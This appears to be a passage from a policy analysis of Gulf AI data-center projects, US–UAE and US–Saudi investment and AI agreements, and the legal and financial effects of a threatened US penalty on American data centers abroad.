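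Considerably more capacity is under construction. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi should provide 200 MW, Humain's sites in Riyadh and Dammam up to another 200 MW, and Oxagon 100 MW. Microsoft's expansion with Khazna would add 200 MW if work began in time to meet the companies' deadline. The total is about 700 MW, or more if G42 has started other buildings in Abu Dhabi since the last satellite image.

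The UAE campus and Humain's plan together come to more than 11 GW. About 500 MW of that, or less than 5%, is under construction, not counting Microsoft's expansion, which is separate from both. Nearly all the rest has only been announced or designed.

The table covers the main projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. "Unclear" means that the companies' announcements don't settle the point.

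| Project | Owner | Operator | User | Planned power | Power running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely owner of the chips too) | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW under construction | 0 MW (estimate, Nov 2026) |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | Unclear; G42 leads | G42 with US companies | US hyperscalers, none named | 4 GW, announced | None |
| Microsoft expansion, UAE | Khazna (likely) | Khazna | Microsoft and its cloud customers | 200 MW, due to start by end of 2026 | Unclear |
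| Humain sites, Riyadh and Dammam | Humain | Humain | Unclear | Up to 200 MW, under construction in 2025 | Unclear |
| Humain's Nvidia cloud | Humain | Humain | Cloud customers | 35.1 MW by 2027 | 1.1 MW (Sept 2026) |
| Humain–Nvidia plan of October 2026 | Humain (likely) | Humain (likely) | Unclear | Up to 84 MW, in phases | Unclear |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Joint venture | Unclear | Humain's customers | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Some, amount unclear (Aug 2026) |
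| xAI–Humain data center | Unclear | Unclear | xAI (likely) | 500 MW or more, announced | None (Nov 2026) |
| Amazon AI zone, Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Amazon (likely) | Amazon's cloud customers | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | Unclear |
| Microsoft region, eastern Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Microsoft (likely) | Microsoft's cloud customers | Unclear; due Nov 2026 | Unclear |
| DataVolt, Oxagon | DataVolt, with Humain in 100 MW | DataVolt (likely) | Unclear | 360 MW, with 100 MW under construction | None (Aug 2026) |
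| Amazon cloud sites, UAE and Bahrain | Amazon (likely) | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | Already built | Unclear; service disrupted (Sept 2026) |

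## What have the US and Gulf governments promised each other?

The US agreed to let the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy its most advanced AI technology. In return, both countries agreed to guard that technology and to invest heavily in the United States. The UAE went furthest, promising to back American data centers at least as large as its own. The published terms of these deals do not protect American companies in the Gulf from a later US tax.

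### The UAE's agreement

The investment pledge came before the AI agreement. In March 2025 Trump met Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chair of its AI council. After the meeting the UAE committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion "investment framework" in the United States, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025).

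The US and the UAE signed the AI agreement in May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, and announced a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a fact sheet, gives the fullest public wording of the UAE's pledge to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology to anyone not allowed to have it. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the two governments would also tighten checks on who uses the compute.

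In exchange, the UAE would get what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "the world's leading American tech stack", meaning chips, cloud services and AI models that work together. The two governments would also make it more efficient for Emirati funds to invest in the US, according to a Commerce Department statement quoted in Middle East AI News' *UAE-US to launch AI cluster with 5GW data centre in Abu Dhabi*.

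The data center pledge doesn't make clear how much the UAE must invest. "Large" and "powerful" suggest that the UAE has to match the size of its own sites, but "invest in" could cover a small stake. If an Emirati fund paid a tenth of the cost of a 2 GW data center in Texas, the UAE could count either all 2 GW or only 200 MW toward its pledge under the published wording. The fact sheet also gives no deadline.

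A later report, NDTV's *Trump team approves Nvidia chip sales for US projects in UAE*, from October 2025, said the UAE would invest one dollar for every dollar's worth of chips it received. That rule depends on the price of the chips, while the White House's wording depends on the size of the data centers.

For now, the pledge on size should be easy to keep. Market estimates cited by the magazine Al Majalla in July 2026 put the total capacity of all data centers in the six Gulf monarchies at just over 850 MW, and only some of that is in the UAE. One very large US site could match the whole total. The pledge would become expensive if the Abu Dhabi campus reached 5 GW. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the campus's first gigawatt at $37.9 billion. At that rate, 5 GW in the United States would cost about $190 billion, though that is only about a seventh of the $1.4 trillion.

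### What has the UAE invested so far?

Emirati officials have named investments but have not given a total. In her July 2026 article, Almheiri wrote that Core42, a G42 company, was tripling its US data-center capacity, and that the UAE was investing in the AI companies Anthropic and xAI. She also mentioned a $375 million award to GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker backed by the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, but that money came from the US Commerce Department, not the UAE.

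Of these, only Core42's expansion clearly fits the pledge on data centers, and Almheiri didn't say how much capacity Core42 had before the expansion. The stakes in Anthropic and xAI may help pay for data centers indirectly, because both companies need a lot of compute.

The $1.4 trillion target is much harder to meet. It works out to $140 billion a year, while the White House put the UAE's entire stock of foreign direct investment in the US at $35 billion in 2023. Direct investment excludes small shareholdings, which sovereign wealth funds often prefer, so the UAE's total investment may have been higher. Even so, the UAE would have to invest far faster than it used to. The framework also covers energy, biotechnology, manufacturing and other industries, so the UAE could make good progress toward the target without paying for many data centers.

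Washington has used chip exports to secure some of the promised investment. In October 2025 it approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE, but only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount, a US official said in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The official wouldn't give the value of the shipments or the investment. NDTV reported that the timing of further permits would depend partly on how the UAE's plans developed.

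The UAE also had to wait for what it was promised. G42 did not get permission to buy advanced chips for itself until November 2025, six months after Trump's visit, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes.

### Saudi Arabia's agreement

Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the US when Trump visited in May 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised that to almost $1 trillion when he came to Washington that November.

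The two countries signed an AI agreement during the same visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes it in one sentence as a memorandum of understanding that gave the kingdom access to "world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology from "foreign influence". Kelley reports in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* that the White House had no further details to offer when a reporter asked.

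A joint statement the next day described a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership", which may be the same agreement under another name. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed it. According to the US Department of State's *The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2025), it covered the supply of advanced chips, AI infrastructure and investment between the two countries. It would also use Saudi Arabia's land, energy and location to "build AI technology clusters to serve local, regional, and global demand".

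Rubio signed an agreement to help Saudi Arabia sell computing worldwide. A year and a day later, he appeared with Trump at the news conference where Trump threatened to penalize US data centers abroad.

Neither the fact sheet nor the joint statement includes a matching rule like the UAE's. Saudi Arabia can spend its $1 trillion on American infrastructure, technology and industry, so building a data center in Riyadh doesn't commit it to paying for one in the United States.

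### Qatar and Pax Silica

Qatar's AI arrangements with the US are looser. The biggest one Al Majalla described is a five-year commercial software deal with an American company, Scale AI, to use AI in Qatar's government services. Qatar's AI commitments to the US government come mainly from an international initiative called Pax Silica.

The State Department set up Pax Silica to secure AI supply chains among friendly countries, from minerals to chips and data centers. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The UAE signed in January 2026, and Qatar joined the same year. At a second summit in Washington in June, Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE signed an AI statement committing them to favor growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

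*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), as published by the Australian government, is mostly a list of hopes. The members "encourage", "seek" and "intend" to do things together, and will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They want to protect private investment from overcapacity and unfair dumping (selling goods abroad at artificially low prices), but they don't mention taxes.

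Jeffrey Bean, a fellow at the research group ORF America, supports the initiative but acknowledged that critics had called it non-binding and unfocused. His paper *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results after the June summit. One proposal would combine investment from Mubadala, Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek, but Bean thought the initiative still needed "a few early wins".

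Membership also seems to offer little protection from Trump. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) listed Finland as a member, and the only project Trump said he was stopping was in Finland.

### Rubio's Gulf tour

Rubio visited the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain from 23 to 25 June 2026. *Secretary Rubio’s Travel to the UAE, Kuwait, and Bahrain*, by the State Department's spokesperson, Pigott (2026), listed the topics as the memorandum of understanding with Iran, safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, and peace and stability in the region. The list didn't include AI, so the official record gives little support to Al Majalla's claim that the trip proved AI had changed what Washington wanted from the Gulf.

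Rubio publicly reassured Gulf governments about Iran. "We're going to be completely aligned with our partners in the Gulf," he told reporters in Kuwait, according to Reuters' *Rubio says U.S. won't do anything that would undermine Gulf security* (2026). His tour ended in Bahrain, where he met Gulf foreign ministers. Their long joint statement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Joint Statement Following the Ministerial Meeting* (2026), covered Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Gaza and Iraq but did not mention AI or data centers.

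Rubio's tour produced no published promise that a Gulf government could now cite against the tax, though he may have discussed AI in private. The UAE's state news agency, WAM, reported only that he and the country's president had reviewed "strategic cooperation" (*UAE President receives US Secretary of State*, 2026). The Pax Silica summit, a separate meeting on AI, opened in Washington on the last day of his tour.

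### The program to export American AI

While making these agreements, the Trump administration was building a program to sell American AI abroad. Trump ordered it in July 2025. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* says the aims were to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from US adversaries.

Groups of American companies put together "full-stack" packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications, and the Commerce Department chooses which packages to support. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a chosen package may get priority in government export promotion and export license reviews, as well as referrals for federal financing. On the program's website, the department calls the packages a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers.

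Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department announced the first 33 winning groups in the same week as Trump's threat. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported on the selection the day before the news conference. From 30 November, ten days after the threat, companies could apply for support with specific foreign deals, according to Cailian Press's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

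The UAE and Saudi Arabia are obvious customers, but the program doesn't entitle any country to buy. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) noted that federal help for the American companies would also be conditional. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that the chosen companies could include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which have projects in the Gulf. A company could therefore get the Commerce Department's help with a sale abroad and also be taxed for a data center there.

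### Which promises are binding?

The commitment with the strongest claim to be binding covers security and predates Trump's second term. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies announced an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that they had developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy describes the agreement's standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection as binding.

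G42 is testing a newer, voluntary security measure called the Common Operating Picture, which would let American partners see in real time how US chips in the UAE are being used. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised it as "a voluntary framework". G42 could presumably stop using it, although that would put its supply of chips at risk.

The investment pledges look like statements of intent. The public summaries include no yearly targets, no penalty for falling short, and no arbiter for disputes. In practice, the US can enforce the UAE's pledge by holding back chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can put pressure on Washington by slowing their investments, but that would give American officials a reason to slow chip deliveries as well.

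The US–Saudi joint statement, the Pax Silica Declaration and the White House's summaries of the two AI agreements contain no promise about how the US will treat American companies that build in the Gulf, including how it will tax them. Even a treaty might not have protected them, because under US law Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute.

### Does the threat contradict earlier US policy?

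Trump's own officials have made the best case that AI projects abroad support American leadership in AI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (March 2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said that this leadership depended on being able to "export our AI to allies around the world". Lutnick had gone further when he announced the UAE agreement, saying that American companies would operate the data centers there and sell cloud services throughout the region. He called the deal a milestone toward Trump's vision of American dominance in AI.

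Some outside analysts agreed that data centers in the Gulf would help the US compete with China. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research group in Washington, argued in *Foreign Policy* in July 2025 that the US should build them in Dubai and Riyadh. In a passage that the UAE Embassy quotes, he called a Gulf AI industry aligned with American companies a "force multiplier" that could outdo China's efforts to spread its technology. *Al Majalla* argued a year later that the more the Gulf relied on American chips and cloud services, the less room China would have there.

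Both wrote before the threat, but Trump's explanation for it is almost the reverse of their argument. He said that China would "take all of them" if data centers went to other countries, whereas Soliman expected American data centers abroad to keep China out.

Which of them is right depends largely on security. If G42's monitoring works and American companies run the machines, China would gain little from a data center in Abu Dhabi, but a poorly guarded site could give Chinese companies computing power that they can't legally buy. The agreement with the UAE was supposed to reward good security, whereas a tax on every foreign data center would treat secure and poorly guarded sites alike.

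The threat also arguably fits a policy of putting American sites first. Rainey reported that Trump believes the most advanced AI must remain in American hands. Trump had already obtained a pledge from the UAE to back at least as much capacity in the US as it builds at home, which should keep the US from ending up with the smaller share.

The export program is compatible with that policy too, at least in theory. Nvidia can sell chips to Humain, and OpenAI can sell its models to a Saudi bank, without either company building anything in Saudi Arabia. Trump may be happy for American companies to sell AI abroad as long as they build their own data centers at home. But that doesn't explain why he attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, which was meant mainly for American tenants.

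Trump may also want more Gulf money for American data centers. No official has said so, and the idea is based on how his administration has bargained before. It approved chips for the UAE after seeing investment plans, and Saudi Arabia's pledge grew by almost $400 billion in the six months before it got its AI agreement. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East who now advises Cisco, has praised Gulf states for being willing to "reinvest dollar for dollar" in American construction. Cisco supplies projects in both countries, so it has an interest in such deals.

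Trump was more likely thinking about voters and China than bargaining with the Gulf. He threatened American companies, gave Finland as his example, didn't say what a foreign government could do to avoid the tax, and admitted that he hadn't told his staff. He could still use the threat to bargain later. Saudi Arabia would be the easier target, because it hasn't yet promised to match its data centers with American ones. The UAE could reply that it has already made that promise.

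The threat therefore fits Trump's wish for more data centers in the US, but it conflicts with his 2025 deal, which let the UAE build on condition that it also invested in America. The UAE's pledge grows with the capacity it builds at home, so a tax that stopped construction in Abu Dhabi would also reduce the amount it must invest in the US.

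## Which Gulf projects could a US penalty reach?

A tax on owning data centers abroad would apply to American companies' own sites in the Gulf, but not to those owned by G42 and Humain. A tax on operating or renting them would also affect OpenAI and Oracle in Abu Dhabi, even though G42 owns the site. A charge on AI chips could affect any project, including those that involve no American company.

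The first premise of the opportunity argument, that a penalty would spare Gulf-owned sites, therefore depends on the legal route Trump uses. He would need Congress to pass the kind of tax that most clearly spares them, and several of the measures he could try alone would not spare those sites.

### Could Trump impose the tax himself?

The penalty probably could not be a tariff under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives presidents economic powers in a declared emergency. Trump used the act in 2025 to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that it does not authorize tariffs. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the core of the 6–3 decision as a distinction between regulating imports,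 which the act allows, and taxing them, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

The case concerned tariffs, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a tax on a foreign data center. The act mentions importing, which gives tariffs some connection to it, but it never mentions taxes. The government also couldn't name any other law in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate the trading of securities but can't tax it.

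Trump's lawyers might argue that if he can forbid a company to build in Finland, he can also take the milder step of taxing it for building there. A majority of the justices rejected a similar argument about tariffs, holding that tariffs differ from the act's other powers "in kind, not degree", because they raise money for the Treasury.

This leaves Trump with a better legal case for a ban than for a tax. IEEPA lets a president prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. Almost any overseas data center involves such property, since someone local sells the land, supplies the power or owns the building. President Biden set a precedent in 2023 when he used the act to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

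Trump would first have to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chinese access to American computing power might qualify. A Google data center in Finland seems less likely to, though Trump declared an emergency in 2025 over something as broad as trade deficits. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, so the new Democratic majority would need two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto.

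A worldwide ban could still fail in court. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize the president to make decisions of great economic importance. Those three might require clearer wording than "prohibit" before they let a president stop a whole industry from building abroad.

If a ban survived, the fines for breaking it could reach twice the value of the transaction. Fines that large would fit Trump's phrase "tremendous penalties", but paying one wouldn't allow a company to carry on building. The ban could also cover leases, operating contracts and sales of equipment. Humain could go on building in Riyadh, but it might lose its American partners.

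Section 891 of the tax code lets a president double US income tax rates on the citizens and companies of a country that imposes "discriminatory or extraterritorial taxes" on Americans. The National Law Review noted that no president had ever invoked it. Because it targets foreign companies, Trump could use it to raise taxes on G42's business in the United States, but not on an Amazon data center in Bahrain.

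### A new tax from Congress

Congress could tax American companies' foreign data centers directly. Revenue bills have to start in the House, which Democrats will control from January, and many of their voters favor taxing data centers. But the main Democratic proposal concerns data centers in the United States.

In August 2026, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) called for a low single-digit percentage tax on the gross receipts of American data centers. Trump has threatened to penalize US data centers abroad instead, but the proposal is still the best available guide to how a tax on foreign sites might work, because it addresses who pays when one company owns a data center, another runs it and a third uses it.

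The operator would owe the proposed tax, even if another company owns the site. The operator is defined as the company that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services.

The staff also tried to stop companies from avoiding the tax through clever contracts. One of their examples is a hyperscaler that owns no part of a data center but commits, before construction starts, to rent all of it for many years. Another is a company that uses its own data center for its own AI service, so no customer pays separately for the compute.

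In such cases, the government would estimate the least that the data center should have earned by adding up a share of the cost of the buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as wages and electricity, and a typical profit for the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on the higher of that amount and its actual receipts. The rule would cover any site that a very large operator owns, leases or runs; the staff suggested a threshold of $25 billion in data-center assets. It would also apply if one customer used more than half of a site and spent at least $2 billion a year on data-center services. Financing or guarantees that amounted to control could also trigger it.

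The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve Americans, but they proposed a rule for data centers in space. If the owner of one claimed to be outside the US tax system, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. Congress could use the same method in the Gulf. OpenAI, for example, would withhold tax from its payments to G42, and G42 would either accept less money or charge OpenAI more.

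Trump and the Democrats have some room to bargain. Democrats who tax data centers at home will worry that companies will move abroad to avoid the tax, and a tax on foreign sites would discourage that. But Trump would have to accept a tax on American data centers, which he wants more of.

### Taxes on foreign profits and equipment

Congress could also change taxes that American companies already pay. The US taxes most profits of their foreign subsidiaries at an effective rate of 12.6%, before credits for foreign taxes, compared with 21% on domestic profits. Raising the foreign rate would make the Gulf less attractive, but it would also raise taxes on drug makers and banks unless Congress wrote a special rule for data centers.

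US tax rules on equipment already favor building data centers in the United States. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of many data-center components at once, including cooling, electrical systems and AI hardware, according to the accounting firm BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. Companies must spread the deductions for equipment used mainly outside the US over several years. The law also ended a tax exemption for part of the return on foreign buildings and machines.

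The Democratic proposal would take the immediate deduction away from new American data centers, which would shrink their advantage over foreign ones.

These changes could affect an American tenant in the Gulf, because an income tax applies to the tenant's profits whether or not it owns the building. None of them would tax what G42 or Humain earns there.

### Tariffs on chips

A tariff is a tax on imported goods, so it doesn't apply to a building in Abu Dhabi. One tariff law that the Supreme Court cited in February also caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days, while others require an investigation first.

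Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is slightly more promising because it also allows fees on a foreign country's services, which might include compute that Americans buy from a Gulf data center. But the US would first have to find that the foreign government had treated American commerce unfairly. That finding would be awkward in the UAE's case, because the US had invited it to build.

The chips are easier to tax. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which covers imports that threaten national security. The order exempts chips for American data centers and many other domestic uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It therefore already favors domestic data centers over foreign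 ones, as the penalty Trump threatened in November would.

A chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi would still escape the tariff. The administration requires H200s bound for China to stop in the United States for testing so it can collect the 25% tariff when they arrive. The Commerce Department could write a similar rule for the Gulf, but Trump would probably also have to widen the tariff, since Stargate UAE is due to use newer chips.

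Such a charge would fall on G42 and Humain as much as on Microsoft. Its legal basis is also shaky. Section 232 lets a president adjust imports, and critics could say that the government was instead, in the Congressional Research Service's words, "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Defenders could answer that companies can avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway on trade.

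### Fees and conditions on export licenses

The US controls exports of advanced chips through licenses, and its authority does not depend on who owns the data center. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, whether by Americans or foreigners. Washington can refuse a license for a Gulf-owned site or require strict security as a condition of granting it.

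The act doesn't let the government charge for licenses, but the Trump administration has already obtained money from companies that needed them. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said it could spread to other industries, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025).

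Several former officials doubted that the US cut of revenue from chip exports to China was legal. One official at BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls, said the licenses did not mention the payment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The later 25% tariff on chips for China gave the charge a firmer legal basis, at least in theory, by moving it from export licensing to customs.

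Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argued in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the move changed nothing important. She called the tariff the price of getting a license, whichever office collects the money. The Congressional Research Service, however, found no court decision interpreting the ban on license fees and thought either side could win.

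The Constitution's Export Clause is another obstacle. It forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and Congress can't override it. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because they burdened exporting. But it allowed an ordinary income tax on a company that mostly exported goods. Congress could therefore tax OpenAI's profits from Abu Dhabi, but it probably couldn't tax the chips' export from Texas.

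Trump would have trouble designing a chip charge that avoids this clause. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan may fall outside it, since Dong notes that some cases apply it only to goods leaving American soil. But those chips never pass through US customs, where the government could collect a tariff. Routing them through the United States would let the government collect it, but would also strengthen the constitutional objection.

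Even an unlawful charge might last for years if nobody challenged it. Chip companies have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licenses even if they won. Dong thought competitors, customers and some states could sue over the China charges. G42 or Humain might have a similar claim as a buyer of taxed chips. But Dong expected Chinese buyers to pay rather than go to court, and Gulf companies that need Washington's approval for their next shipment would probably do the same.

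Washington can also demand investment instead of a fee. The matching investment it required from the UAE in October 2025 went to American projects rather than the Treasury, so the ban on license fees is less of an obstacle. If Trump wanted to make Gulf-owned data centers more expensive, demanding more investment for each shipment would be easier than creating a new tax.

### Pressure through federal contracts

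When the government buys cloud services, Trump could also favor companies that build data centers in the US. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Presidents have long used a 1949 procurement law to set conditions for federal contractors, though when Biden used it to require vaccinations, courts blocked the requirement in much of the country.

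Federal contract rules could cover a company that rents data centers in the Gulf as easily as one that builds them there. The rules would matter little to G42 or Humain, which don't depend on federal cloud contracts. They might not deter the four American companies either, because the combined contract ceiling for all four is $9 billion over several years, while a single gigawatt of AI data centers can cost about $40 billion.

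### Does "build" include renting, operating or supplying?

A US penalty would most clearly reach a site that an American company builds for itself. Amazon's cloud sites in Bahrain and the UAE are the closest Gulf examples, but a tax on new construction might not apply to them until Amazon expanded them.

Stargate UAE is harder to classify. G42 is building it and probably owns the chips, so OpenAI and Oracle could say that they aren't building anything. But the Senate Democratic staff's approach would tax operators. If Congress applied it abroad, OpenAI and Oracle would owe the tax because they operate the site, even though they don't own it.

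Whether a US penalty would reach Microsoft's 200 MW expansion in the UAE depends on how the law is worded. Khazna will run the building, and Microsoft will sell cloud services from it, but the staff defined an operator as if one company did both. If the operator is the company that runs the building, it is Emirati and Microsoft might owe nothing, whereas Microsoft would pay if the operator is the company that sells the services. Congress could avoid the question by taxing the rent Microsoft pays.

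A Gulf company that only buys American chips is safest from a tax on building data centers. When Humain runs its own cloud on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia is only a supplier. Selling chips isn't construction in the ordinary sense, and taxing it as construction would undercut Trump's program to export American AI. But Humain needs export licenses to operate that cloud, so it has no protection if Washington uses chip exports as leverage. The planned joint venture between Humain, AMD and Cisco is riskier than a simple sale because AMD and Cisco may own part of what it builds.

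The table shows which deals each measure could affect.

| Measure | Who must act | US-owned site | Gulf-owned site that a US company runs or rents | Gulf-owned site that only buys US chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on owning or building | Congress | Yes | Only the US company's own equipment | No |
| Tax on operating | Congress | Yes | Yes, if the US company is the operator | No |
| Tax on rent | Congress | No | Yes | No |
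| Higher tax on foreign profits | Congress | Yes | Yes, on the US company's profits | Only a US supplier's foreign profits |
| Emergency ban | President | Yes | Yes, if it covers leases and services | Yes, if it covers chip sales |
| Tariff on chips sent through the US | President and Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of export licenses | Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal contract rules | President and agencies | Yes | Yes, if they cover tenants and operators | Possibly the US supplier |

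A tax that applied only to owners would be easy to avoid. Amazon could sell a half-built site to a Gulf company and rent it back. The data center would stay in the Gulf and serve the same customers, and the US would collect almost nothing. That would suit G42 and Humain, but it would give Trump none of the construction he wants, so anyone drafting the tax would have good reason to include tenants.

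### How much could a penalty cost?

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. If power in the Gulf costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than at an American site, its operator saves about $263 million a year.

The site itself costs far more, about $40 billion based on Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE. A one-time 10% tax would be $4 billion. The savings on power would take about 15 years to cover that, and AI chips may be out of date long before then.

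The example assumes a 3-cent difference, full load and equal construction costs in both countries, and it ignores interest. If the gigawatt covers only the computers, then cooling and other equipment could add 20–50% to the electricity use. The tax would then equal 10 to 13 years of savings instead of 15.

A 1% tax would cost the company $400 million, which it would recover through savings on power in about a year and a half. At 5%, recovery would take almost eight years, and at 25%, 38 years. If the chips last five years, a tax of just over 3% would cancel all the savings on power in that time.

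Ownership of the chips matters almost as much. Suppose also that chips and other computing equipment account for $25 billion of the $40 billion, and the building for the rest. The table compares four versions of the site.

| Who owns what | US charge | Cost | Compared with the power saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company owns everything | 10% of the full cost | $4 billion once | 15 years |
| Gulf company owns the building, US tenant owns the chips | 10% of the chips' cost | $2.5 billion once | 9.5 years |
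| Gulf company owns everything, US company rents | 10% of the rent | $575 million a year | More than twice the saving every year |
| Gulf company owns everything, no US tenant | 25% tariff on the chips | Up to $6.25 billion once | Up to 24 years |

The rent in the third version is $5.75 billion a year, enough to pay for the chips over five years and the building over 20. A real landlord would also charge for power, interest and profit, so the tax would be higher. If Congress taxed ownership instead of rent, the tenant would owe nothing. Stargate UAE appears to have this structure, so OpenAI could face either no tax or a very large one for the same building.

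The tenant could bear a lower tax on rent. A 3% tax would cost it about $173 million a year and leave it with some of its saving on power. That rate is within the low single digits that the Senate Democratic staff proposed for domestic receipts. At about 4.6%, the tax would cancel the saving.

The last version poses the biggest problem for the opportunity argument. It has no American owner, operator or tenant, yet a chip tariff at the rate Trump already charges on some chips could cost it more than a 10% tax would cost an American-owned site. Nvidia might absorb part of the tariff by cutting its prices, but it has little reason to while demand for its chips is so strong.

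These comparisons make a tax look prohibitive partly because they count cheaper power as the only benefit of building in the Gulf. Companies also build there because local investors will pay for the site or because they can't get enough electricity quickly at home. If G42 provides the $40 billion, OpenAI can spend its own money elsewhere, which is probably worth much more to it than $263 million a year.

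An estimate for the United States also suggests that many projects could survive a fairly high tax. The CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, calculated that a 15.6% tax on data-center construction would move, cancel or delay about 20% of the building planned there for 2026–2030, while the other 80% or so would go ahead as planned. The group was arguing against higher costs, so it had no reason to understate the damage.

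The response in the Gulf would depend on who the data centers' customers are. A company that trains AI models can often do so in Texas as well as in Abu Dhabi, and might choose Texas if the tax were large. A Saudi bank that has to keep its data in the kingdom can't use a data center in Texas. An American cloud company could pass the tax on to the bank, but Humain could then offer a lower price, provided that the tax didn't apply to Humain's chips too.

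## Could Gulf companies build the data centers themselves and find customers?

Gulf companies can build data centers without American developers. Paying for the chips and finding customers are harder, because most of the UAE's planned capacity is meant for American tenants. Gulf builders would gain from a US penalty that drove out American developers without affecting those tenants. But losing even a tenth of the planned American tenancies would cancel that gain.

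### The builders

Khazna has the most experience. G42 owns most of the company, which was running 29 data centers across the UAE in 2025, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. *UAE data centre capacity poised to grow 165%* (Al Badi, 2025) reported that researchers at the bank Emirates NBD expected the country's total capacity to grow by 165% to 950 MW by 2028, with Khazna in the lead. That implies the whole country had about 360 MW to start with. The first phase of Stargate UAE is 200 MW, so Khazna is now working on a much larger scale than it is used to.

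Saudi data center capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures cited in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Humain has hired a Riyadh company, Al Moammar Information Systems, to design and build data centers within 12 months for an estimated $501 million.

The parent group of DataVolt, the developer at Oxagon, also started Acwa, now a large developer of power and water plants. That connection is useful because data centers need a lot of power and water. Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt was trying to sharply shorten the development time of its $1 billion data center at Oxagon.

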